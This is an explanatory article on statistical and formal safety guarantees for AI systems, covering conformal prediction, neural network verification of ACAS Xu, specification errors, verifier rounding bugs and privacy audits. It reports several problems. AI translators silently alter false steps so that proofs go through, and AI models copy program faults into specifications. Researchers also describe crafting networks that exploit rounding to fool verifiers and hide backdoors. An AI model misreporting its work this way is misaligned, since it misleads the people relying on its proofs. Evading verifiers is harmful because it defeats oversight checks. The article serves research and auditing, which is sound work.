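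To use this bound, engineers have to know the distance, which is impractical to estimate without formulas for both distributions. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives a bound from another measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is never larger than the first distance and often much smaller. This helps, but someone still has to know or assume how far the data will shift.

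In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) suggest giving recent cases more weight when data drift gradually. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90 per cent for a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted version stayed close to 90 per cent. They acknowledge that anyone who uses their method implicitly assumes the weighted shift is small.

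### Long-run averages and promises for each step

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the shift by learning from each mistake. At step $t$, their method builds its set using an adjustable error rate $\alpha_t$ in place of the target $\alpha$. Once the true answer is known, it updates the rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

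Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. A miss makes the next set larger, and a success makes it slightly smaller. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss.

Over $T$ steps, the average error rate therefore differs from the target by at most about $1/(\gamma T)$, whatever the data. With Gibbs and Candès' step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, this limit is 20 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 2 points after 10,000. In their tests on share prices, including the 2008 financial crisis, coverage over two-year windows stayed near its 90 per cent target, while coverage without the updates strayed far from it.

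Correct average coverage does little to guarantee coverage at any single step. For example, a method that outputs every possible answer at nine steps out of every ten, and no answer at the tenth, has 90 per cent average coverage on any data.

The adaptive method can also fail for a while and still meet its guarantee. Suppose the target error rate is 2 per cent and a robot's predictions are exact for 9,800 steps, or 33 minutes at five decisions per second. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0001, until it reaches 1 and the method no longer leaves any safety margin. If the floor then becomes icy, the method can miss for about 200 steps in a row, or 40 seconds, before $\alpha_t$ falls below zero. The average error rate over the whole period is still 2 per cent, which meets the target.

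Guaranteeing coverage close to the target at each step requires more assumptions. Gibbs and Candès proved such a guarantee for a known amount of shift, data from a particular kind of random process, and a prediction model that is never retrained. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) says that none of these assumptions can reasonably be expected to hold in practice, and derives a more general bound.

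The two goals can conflict even when the data do not shift. A method with an error rate of exactly 10 per cent at every step makes about 1,000 errors in 10,000 steps, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 30. To keep the total much closer to 1,000, a method must sometimes use sets that are too large or too small. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this is unavoidable if the permitted deviation of the average error rate shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their result applies to Gibbs and Candès' bound, which shrinks as $1/T$.

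### An audit of adaptive shielding

The difference between a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds at each step matters in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025). The paper trains simulated robots whose friction, mass and other properties change from run to run. A shield predicts the result of each candidate action and blocks actions that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. Its safety margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction.

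Their theorem states that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the target error rate of the predictions, set to 2 per cent in the experiments. The proof has three steps:

1. At each step, the prediction error is within a margin $\Gamma_t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
2. If so, the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle are each wrong by at most $\Gamma_t$. An action with a predicted clearance of more than the safe distance plus $2\Gamma_t$ is therefore safe.
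3. If such an action exists, the chance of an unsafe step is at most $\delta$. If none exists, it may be as high as 1. Averaging over all steps gives the bound.

The theorem requires only that the bound hold for "some" $\bar\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $\bar\epsilon = 1$ the bound is 100 per cent, so the theorem as written is true of any robot. The proof defines $\bar\epsilon$ more usefully, as the average share of steps at which no action passes the check. But none of the paper's four performance measures records this share, so a reader can't calculate the bound for the robots in the experiments.

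The proof starts with an assumption that, according to the proof sketch, holds if the adaptive procedure "maintains calibration". But for arbitrary data, Gibbs and Candès' result guarantees only long-run average coverage. In their appendix, Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the data are not exchangeable and present the adaptive procedure as the remedy. The shield also changes the data. The robot collects its first calibration data in the first 100 steps of each run, before the conformal margin applies, and the margin then affects which actions the robot takes.

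A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds without this assumption. If the rest of the argument is correct, a step can be unsafe only if the prediction error exceeds the margin or no action passes the check. The average share of unsafe steps is therefore at most the average error rate plus $\bar\epsilon$, and the long-run guarantee brings the average error rate to $\delta$, but only over many steps. In a run of 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.005, the guarantee allows an error rate of about 22 per cent instead of 2 per cent. It also allows the errors to cluster when the robot is near an obstacle.

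The experiments don't show whether the assumption holds. A simulated car driving to a goal was unsafe in 1.8 to 2.7 per cent of steps, depending on how many candidate actions the shield considered. With the underlying learning algorithm alone, it was unsafe in 2.2 per cent. Figures above 2 per cent do not contradict the theorem, because $\bar\epsilon$ is unknown. When another robot had to follow a circle, a different learning algorithm was unsafe in 13.4 per cent of steps. The full method reduced this to between 2.0 and 4.3 per cent, but a modified training objective without the shield achieved 2.2 per cent. Each figure comes from only three training runs.

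Kwon and colleagues are fairly careful about their claim. In the abstract, they say only that prediction errors "connect with bounds on the average cost rate", and in the paper they warn of false confidence and recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection.

### Questions to ask about a statistical guarantee

- Where and when did the calibration data come from, and how many cases were there?
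- Who or what decided which answers were correct, and how often is that labeller wrong?
- How large are the predicted sets, or how much of each answer is left after filtering?
- What is the coverage in each group that matters, and how many calibration cases came from the smallest one?
- Does the promise apply to each step, to an average over many cases or only to the long run?
- How far can the data shift before the bound becomes useless, and how would anyone measure the shift?
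- Does the system learn the true answers during use, and how soon?
- Who checks coverage after release, and what happens when it falls below the target?

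## Formal verification and the choice of property

Formal verification needs no sample of past cases, but even a flawless proof is little help if somebody chose the wrong property.

### How a verifier works

To check a property, a verifier turns a trained network and a region of allowed inputs into constraints, adds the constraint that the property is false, and searches for a violation, meaning values that satisfy every constraint. If no such values exist, the property holds for every input in the region.

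The toy classifier from the discussion of interval propagation illustrates this. It labels an input "pedestrian" if the margin $2h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$ is positive. Here $h_1$ is $x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2$ is $x_1 + x_2$, with negative values replaced by zero (an operation called ReLU). Suppose $x_1 = 0.25$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1.

1. **Encode.** The inputs satisfy $0.15 \le x_1 \le 0.35$ and $0 \le x_2 \le 0.2$. The layers add the equations above. A violation would need a margin of zero or less. All of these constraints are linear except the ReLUs.
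2. **Bound.** The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.15 and 0.55, so its ReLU changes nothing. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.05 and 0.35, so its ReLU may or may not act. The interval bound on the margin is $0 - 0.55 + 0.5 = -0.05$, which settles nothing.
3. **Split.** If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the margin is $x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$, and its smallest value in the region is 0.1. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1$ is zero and the margin is $0.5 - x_1 - x_2$, which is more than 0.1 because both inputs are at most 0.2.
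4. **Answer.** Neither case allows a violation, so the label is always "pedestrian".

If the attacker can change each number by 0.2, the verifier finds a counterexample at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.3$, where the margin is −0.1. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input.

The third possible answer is a timeout, which is no evidence either way about the property. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Its algorithm avoids most of the case splits by letting some ReLU constraints be temporarily violated and repairing them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the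 bounds settled all the others.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare neural network verification tools each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 100 problems can allow an average of at most 3.6 minutes for each. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

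The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN. It uses linear bounds, which account for how each node depends on earlier ones, instead of plain intervals. It computes the bounds on graphics processors and splits cases where they are too loose.

The benchmarks range from networks with 300 ReLUs to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But network size is a poor guide to how hard a proof is, because a larger input region leaves more ReLUs undecided. In 2017, Reluplex timed out on a 300-ReLU network when the property covered almost every possible input. A much larger network can be manageable if the property allows only tiny changes to one image. A claim to have verified a network with millions of parameters therefore means little without the size of the input region.

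Most of these properties also concern a single run of a network. Until 2026, the competition's standard language for properties could not express properties involving several runs of the same network. But a controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects its next input.

### The ACAS Xu case

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a two-gigabyte table. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. These networks, an early prototype, became the best-known test case in neural network verification.

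Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and how soon the two aircraft will lose vertical separation.

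Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
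| If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timeout for 1 network |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for 1 network |
| Four more properties, each for one region and one network | All proved |

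The verifier correctly found 35 counterexamples to the second property, but the behaviour they showed turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the property was too strict to allow this.

The property about an approaching intruder sounds most like collision avoidance. In their introduction, Katz and colleagues write that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is "sufficiently close and on a collision course". The appendix defines this as an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and within about 2.4 degrees of flying directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft's speed must also be at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's at least 960.

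The two aircraft therefore approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, and meet in less than a second. A strong turn at 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. If the two are at the same altitude, even perfect advice comes too late to keep them 500 feet apart. Katz and colleagues use the property to check that the networks give consistent alerts, which is reasonable, but proving it shows almost nothing about whether aircraft collide. A later paper about the same work, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), nevertheless uses the term "safety properties". Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the advice avoids collisions, and left that to future work.

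Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took up this question by analysing the networks and the aircraft together. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so the networks can't blame a failure on bad sensors or slow pilots. Their method works backwards from a near collision, which they define as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation:

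1. Divide all near collisions into groups (about 1.27 million in their first attempt).
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible advisory.
3. Keep only the earlier positions in which the networks would have given that advisory. To make this a finite task, round the positions, speeds and headings before they enter the network.
4. Repeat until no earlier positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.
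5. If the second happens, replay the encounter on the original networks, without rounding.

The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that ended in a near collision on the original networks. In one, a slow aircraft begins its turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but can't get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system causes the near collision by turning it back.

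Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks do not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score for inputs in a small region. The proof does not rule out that aircraft following these networks' advice will come within 500 feet of each other, and in some cases they do.

Bak and Tran obtained a safety proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies to a version of the system that, unlike the prototype, rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

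### Harms that nobody can write as a formula

A near collision is easy to define for ACAS Xu because the distance between the aircraft is one of the inputs. A delivery robot's camera supplies the brightness of many thousands of pixels, and nobody can write "a pedestrian is present" as a condition on those numbers. A rule about upright shapes with two moving legs would miss a wheelchair user, a crouching child and anyone half hidden by a parked van. Engineers train a classifier because they have no explicit rule that works.

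Researchers who lack a formal definition of a pedestrian can prove a substitute property, but each substitute leaves part of the problem unsolved. A robustness property can be stated only for an image that somebody has already labelled. A second network could serve as the definition of a pedestrian, but the proof would then show only that the two networks agree, even where both are wrong. A simulator can draw pedestrians from a formula, but a proof about its images covers only the people and weather it can draw. Engineers can also assume that perception is accurate to within some error and verify the rest of the robot, as Mitsch and colleagues did. The resulting theorem about steering and braking is useful, but it assumes accurate perception, which is the hardest part of the task.

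The same difficulty arises in automated fact-checking. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no generally adopted specification of what an automated fact-checker should guarantee beyond getting its individual tasks right. It concludes that the main obstacle is this missing specification, rather than a lack of verification tools.

### Known and unknown hazards

The standard ISO 21448 covers harm that road vehicles cause when no part has failed, for instance when a camera system misinterprets an unusual scene. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, so that the remaining risk from both is acceptably low.

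A proof may not rule out a hazard that nobody has thought of. Suppose the makers of a delivery robot prove that it never touches an obstacle while moving. A person is walking a dog on a long lead, and the robot's software detects two obstacles with a wide gap between them. The robot drives through the gap, catches the lead and pulls the person over. If the model omits the lead, the theorem still holds, because the robot never touched the person or the dog, which are the only obstacles it covers here.

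A cost function that covers only contact with people and animals also ignores the lead between a dog and its owner. The quickest route may even run between them, in which case the robot learns in training to take it. After the first accident, the makers can add leads to the list of things to avoid, but they still won't have thought of a skipping rope or a patch of wet concrete. Checking more states against the existing rules won't reveal the missing ones, which have to come from trials, accident reports and people who know how pavements are used.

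### Specifications written by AI

AI models can now write many proofs that once took experts months. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the bottleneck in software verification has therefore moved from proving properties to choosing which ones to prove. AI models can write specifications too, but a proof checker can't check whether a specification matches what its user intended.

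In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that translate mathematical reasoning into the proof-checking language Lean. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as correct and had a language model make each step false. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if a prover could prove the translation, the translator had probably corrected the mistake without indicating the change.

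In one of their examples, a step assumes that $3^x = 5$, and the alteration replaces a correct 45 with 51. A step of this kind might be:

$$\text{if } 3^x = 5, \text{ then } 3^{x+2} = 51$$

This is false for real numbers, where $3^x = 5$ means that $x$ is about 1.46 and $3^{x+2} = 9 \times 5 = 45$. But the translator, a specialised model called Kimina, declared $x$ to be a natural number (0, 1, 2, ...). The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27, ..., so $3^x$ is never 5. Because the condition is never true, the "if … then" statement is true whatever follows "then". Lean would also accept a proof that $3^{x+2}$ is 52. When Kimina translated the unaltered step, it correctly declared $x$ to be a real number.

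All four specialised translators in the study often corrected false steps silently. Goedel, the best at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to correct false ones on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training the translators to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected false steps much less often. The test can't detect every kind of unfaithfulness, however. A translator that turned every true step into "0 = 0" and every false step into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

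The wrong number type can also ruin a safety specification. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 5 = 0$. Suppose an AI model writes the requirement "the gap minus the stopping distance is at least zero" and measures both in whole metres, as natural numbers. The requirement is then true for every robot, including one that needs five metres to stop and has only two.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found this type of error in a benchmark for verified code. The benchmark has 161 reference specifications, which are supposed to be correct, but the paper's AI auditors flagged 80 of them as having at least one bug. In 21 cases, the specification was based on a misreading of the problem. Some of the flags may be mistaken, since the count includes any specification that the audit flagged even once.

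A specification can also be right for one case and wrong for others. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote along with proofs about it. One program, an implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, always packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The program passed all its proofs because the specification contained the same error. Tests with known correct answers for the larger versions revealed it.

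Tests can check a specification directly. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) has AI agents write specifications for 581 programming problems and runs those specifications on test cases. A good specification should accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. If the test cases included only correct answers, a specification that accepts everything would pass them all.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how much specifications help AI agents repair real software. Agents that received a correct specification fixed far more problems than agents without one. Agents that wrote their own gained nothing, because their specifications left out some of the required behaviour. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) points out that if an AI model sees a faulty program while writing the specification, it may copy the fault into the specification, and the program will then pass verification.

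Whole systems are harder to specify than single functions. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models could write formal models of eleven real systems. They did well on a spinlock, a simple mechanism that stops two parts of a program from using the same data at once, but badly on Etcd Raft, which keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. The best formal model of Etcd Raft satisfied 92 per cent of the required properties but matched only 15 per cent of the real program's actions, so most of the properties held for a system that behaved differently from the real one. The AI models tested were from mid-2025. Current ones are much stronger, but the SWE-Proof result from September 2026 suggests that writing specifications is still a weakness.

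People can help by specifying in advance what the formal statement should mean. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that the largest improvement came when experts told the AI agents exactly how to represent the numbers and which assumptions they could make. This prevented the agents from silently changing the problem or weakening the theorem.

### What a partial specification can do

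A proof of a narrower property than the one the user asked for can still be useful to someone who knows what it covers, but it is dangerous if people mistake it for a proof of the full requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls such a proof "worthless", which is too harsh.

Checking narrow properties finds real bugs. Katz and colleagues' counterexample about "weak left" confirmed a difference between a network and the original table, and they planned to retrain the network. Bak and Tran's definition of safety ignores manoeuvring intruders and faulty sensors but was enough to show that the prototype was unsafe. It also revealed failures that random testing would probably miss. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of only 0.07 near collisions. The AI-written formal models in SysMoBench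 were incomplete but reproduced known bugs in five systems.

Evidence from ordinary software is similar. In SWE-Proof, the tests missed about a quarter of the defects that verification caught. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), AI agents propose properties and a conventional verifier checks them. The paper reports confirmed defects in both AI-written programs and mature open-source software.

Some properties are useful for almost any program and can be required without knowing what the program is for, such as that it never divides by zero or writes outside its own memory. A proof of this rules out a whole class of failures, including many that attackers exploit. It would not have revealed the FrodoKEM mistake, but it lets reviewers spend their time on other things.

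Writing a specification can also expose gaps in the requirements. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) notes that formalisation makes people state their assumptions and produces counterexamples that reveal omissions. For example, counterexamples to the second ACAS Xu property showed that the requirement did not account for the networks' tendency to repeat earlier advice.

### How to compare a proved property with a hazard list

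1. **List the hazards before reading the property.** Otherwise the list tends to contain whatever the property covers. Use accident reports, near misses and the experience of people who work near the machine.
2. **Translate the formal property back into plain language.** Include every range, unit and number type. This works best if the translator hasn't seen the original requirement.
3. **Check that the property can fail.** Find at least one realistic input that meets its conditions, which would have exposed the error with $3^x = 5$. Then break the system on purpose and confirm that the proof fails. SWE-Proof does this by requiring the original, faulty version of each program to fail verification.
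4. **Go through the hazards one at a time.** For each, ask whether the harm could happen while the property remained true. If it could, the proof does not exclude that hazard.
5. **Find other evidence for the remaining hazards.** This might be a test, a monitor or a physical limit, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone.
6. **Record new hazards during use.** Add each one to the list and repeat the comparison.

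The fourth step gives the following results for ACAS Xu:

| Hazard | Katz and colleagues' proof about an approaching intruder | Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises "clear of conflict" less than a second before a head-on collision | Excluded within the stated region | Excluded if it would lead to a near collision at one of the checks |
| The system advises a turn too late | Not excluded | Excluded at the once-a-second checks, if the system rounds its inputs |
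| The system turns a safe aircraft into the intruder's path | Not excluded | Excluded at the once-a-second checks, if the system rounds its inputs |
| The intruder changes course | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| A sensor reports the wrong distance | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| There are two intruders | Not excluded | Not excluded |

The records from the sixth step also roughly indicate how many hazards are still missing from the list. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 10,000 runs, with at most one problem per run, and 12 types of problem occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then puts the chance that the next run reveals a new type at about 12 in 10,000. At 1,000 runs a day, the fleet would initially meet a new type about once a day. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that somebody notices and reports each problem.

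## The gap between the proof and the running program

A proof is about a description of a program, such as a file of weights or a set of equations. Even if it establishes the right property, it applies to a deployed machine only if the description matches what the machine runs. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be correct for the proof to apply but hasn't been proved correct.

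### The trusted base of a certified network

Suppose the makers of a delivery robot use a verifier to prove that small changes to a camera image can't alter the label "pedestrian". They then rely on at least the following:

- The arithmetic. The proof usually treats the network's numbers as exact, but the robot's processor rounds them to about seven decimal digits, or fewer.
- The verifier. This is a large program, and it often calls other large programs to solve its equations.
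- The network file. After verification, engineers may convert the network to another format or round its weights to eight bits to save memory. The result is a different network.
- The compiler and the mathematical libraries, which turn both the verifier and the network into machine instructions.
- The hardware, including memory chips that occasionally flip a bit.
- The code around the model, which crops and scales the camera image, puts the colours in the right order and passes the label to the steering. If this code swaps red and blue, the certificate is valid for an image that the camera never took.

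### How rounding breaks a proof

Single precision, a common number format, keeps 24 binary digits. From 16,777,216 (which is 2<sup>24</sup>) up to twice that, it can represent only even whole numbers. Consider a toy network that labels an input $x$ "pedestrian" if this margin is positive:

$$(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216 - 0.5$$

For any $x$ between 0.8 and 1, the large numbers cancel in exact arithmetic, the margin is at least 0.3, and the label is "pedestrian". In single precision, $16{,}777{,}216 + x$ rounds to 16,777,216 for every $x$ in this range. Subtracting the large number then leaves zero, so the margin is −0.5 and the label is "lamp post". If the program subtracts the large numbers from each other before adding $x$, the label is "pedestrian" again.

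Someone who supplies a network can choose weights that exploit rounding to mislead a verifier, though ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used this method to build networks whose real robustness was radically different from what a leading verifier calculated. They also showed how to add a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the network's answer, to any network without the verifier detecting it. A very small change to the weights defeats this particular attack, but they expected that other attacks would work.

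An attacker can exploit a verifier's errors without building the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to an already trained network for which a verifier's claim of robustness was false. That verifier was complete, meaning that in theory it can settle every case. They also designed a network that made a verifier with looser bounds give wrong results.

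Certified radii have the same weakness. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, and its certified radius can be exactly the distance from the input to the boundary between the labels. If that distance is 1/3, single precision stores it as 0.33333334, which is slightly too large, so some changes within the stated radius cross the boundary. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) searched systematically for such changes, which in theory should not exist. When ordinary software measured the size of a change, the search succeeded against more than half of random linear classifiers, and in up to 15 per cent of cases against a neural network. It still sometimes succeeded, though less often, when the exact size had to lie within the radius.

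For an honestly built network, errors this small rarely matter in practice, since a camera's noise is far larger than 0.00000001. The makers can also subtract a small margin from every radius. The danger is greater when a buyer relies on a verifier because they don't trust the seller.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* proposes rounded interval arithmetic as a remedy. It works like interval propagation, except that the program always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The program would then report the radius above as 0.33333331. For the toy network, with the margin calculated in the order shown, it would give bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, so it would issue no certificate.

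Even a verifier that rounds carefully may give a guarantee that fails on the running program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes between bounding a network's exact output and bounding the output that a particular computer produces. A verifier that subtracts the toy network's large numbers first will find a margin of about 0.3 or more, however carefully it rounds, but a robot that follows the order in the formula will still output "lamp post". Graphics processors can add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so the verifier may have no single order to copy. The researchers built networks that detect and exploit such differences, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

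### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming mistakes. VNN-COMP penalises wrong answers, but its organisers can recognise a false "proved" only if somebody has a counterexample, and on hard problems often nobody does. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, therefore trained networks to contain counterexamples hidden from standard attacks. Any tool that reports a proof for such a network has a bug, and the test exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

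Another approach is to have the verifier produce evidence that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The toy classifier from the discussion of how a verifier works shows the idea. In the case where $x_1 \ge x_2$, a violation would need $x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5 \le 0$. The verifier can rule this out with two known facts and two multipliers:

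$$1 \times (x_1 - x_2 \ge 0) \quad \text{and} \quad 2 \times (0.2 - x_2 \ge 0)$$

Adding them gives $x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.4 \ge 0$, so the margin is at least 0.1. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do with exact fractions. The proof then no longer depends on most of the verifier being correct. The robot still rounds when it runs the network, though, and the proof covers only the network with exact numbers.

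### Bugs in verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for bugs in programs that already had machine-checked proofs. The researchers reviewed and tested three distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. Such systems run on several servers that have to keep their data consistent, even when messages go missing or a server fails.

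"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others gave clients wrong results. None was in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, which were the main subject of the proofs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, the proof for Chapar, one of the systems studied, assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but Chapar's shim sent messages by a method that allows duplicates. The other five bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools.

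The proofs therefore seem to have worked where they applied, since protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right. The study is also useful to testers, because the bugs came from a small part of the trusted base, mostly where verified and unverified code meet. The study's testing toolkit targets those places and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

For a certified network, the equivalent of the shim is the code that prepares the camera image and acts on the label.

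### A privacy guarantee that the code did not meet

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one example in its training data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let $M$ be the training program, which uses random noise. For every set $S$ of possible results, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

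A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy. The proof gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and an audit gives a lower limit by attacking the program and measuring how well the attack works. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, the claim is false.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the open-source code for a new training method that outperformed the state of the art by a factor of 30. They trained 100,000 image classifiers with one particular image in the training data and 100,000 without it, then tried to tell from each classifier whether it had trained on the image.

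| | Claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$, with $\delta$ = 0.00001 | 0.21 | At least 2.79 |
| Factor by which one image can change a probability, ignoring $\delta$ | At most 1.23 | At least 16 |
| How often the attack says "present" when the image was there | At most 0.22 per cent | 4.9 per cent |

The attack in the last row correctly detects the image in about 5 per cent of cases where it was present and falsely detects it in 0.17 per cent of cases where it was absent. Under the claimed guarantee, the first rate could hardly be higher than the second. Tramèr and colleagues are 99.9999999 per cent confident that the guarantee fails. They write that errors in such proofs and implementations are "surprisingly common".

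An audit like this takes a lot of computation, and it can detect a failure without locating it. Finding the source is even harder in modern private algorithms because they chain many components together. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) therefore proposes grey-box auditing, in which the auditor looks inside the program as well as comparing its inputs and outputs.

### Proofs about compiled code

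Engineers can prove a property of a simplified model of a program, of its source code, or of the machine instructions that the processor runs. A proof about a simplified model is the easiest to get, but it leaves the most to be assumed without proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how a Claude model translated a piece of software into Lean and found real bugs, which led to 16 proposed fixes. They welcome this but point out that it doesn't settle whether the software is correct.

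In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, published proofs about machine instructions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The scope is clearest in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work had four steps:

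1. Take an existing fuzz test, a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a function in a library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on random inputs and watches for crashes.
2. Compile the test and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions.
3. State the theorem: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
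4. Have Claude write a proof, and have the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq check every step.

The verification covered 239 entry points, or about two per library. Each theorem covers more than 10<sup>150,000,000</sup> possible inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Nobody has to read them, because the kernel checks them.

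The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude wrote fixes for them. OpenNET gives the example of a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. If a library needed a fix, a proof can cover only the repaired version, because the theorem is false for the old one.

### What the proofs remove and what remains

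Proving a theorem about the machine instructions removes the compiler from the trusted base. If the compiler had introduced a crash, the theorem would be false and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. The proof also doesn't need a formal definition of the programming language, which for C is long and difficult.

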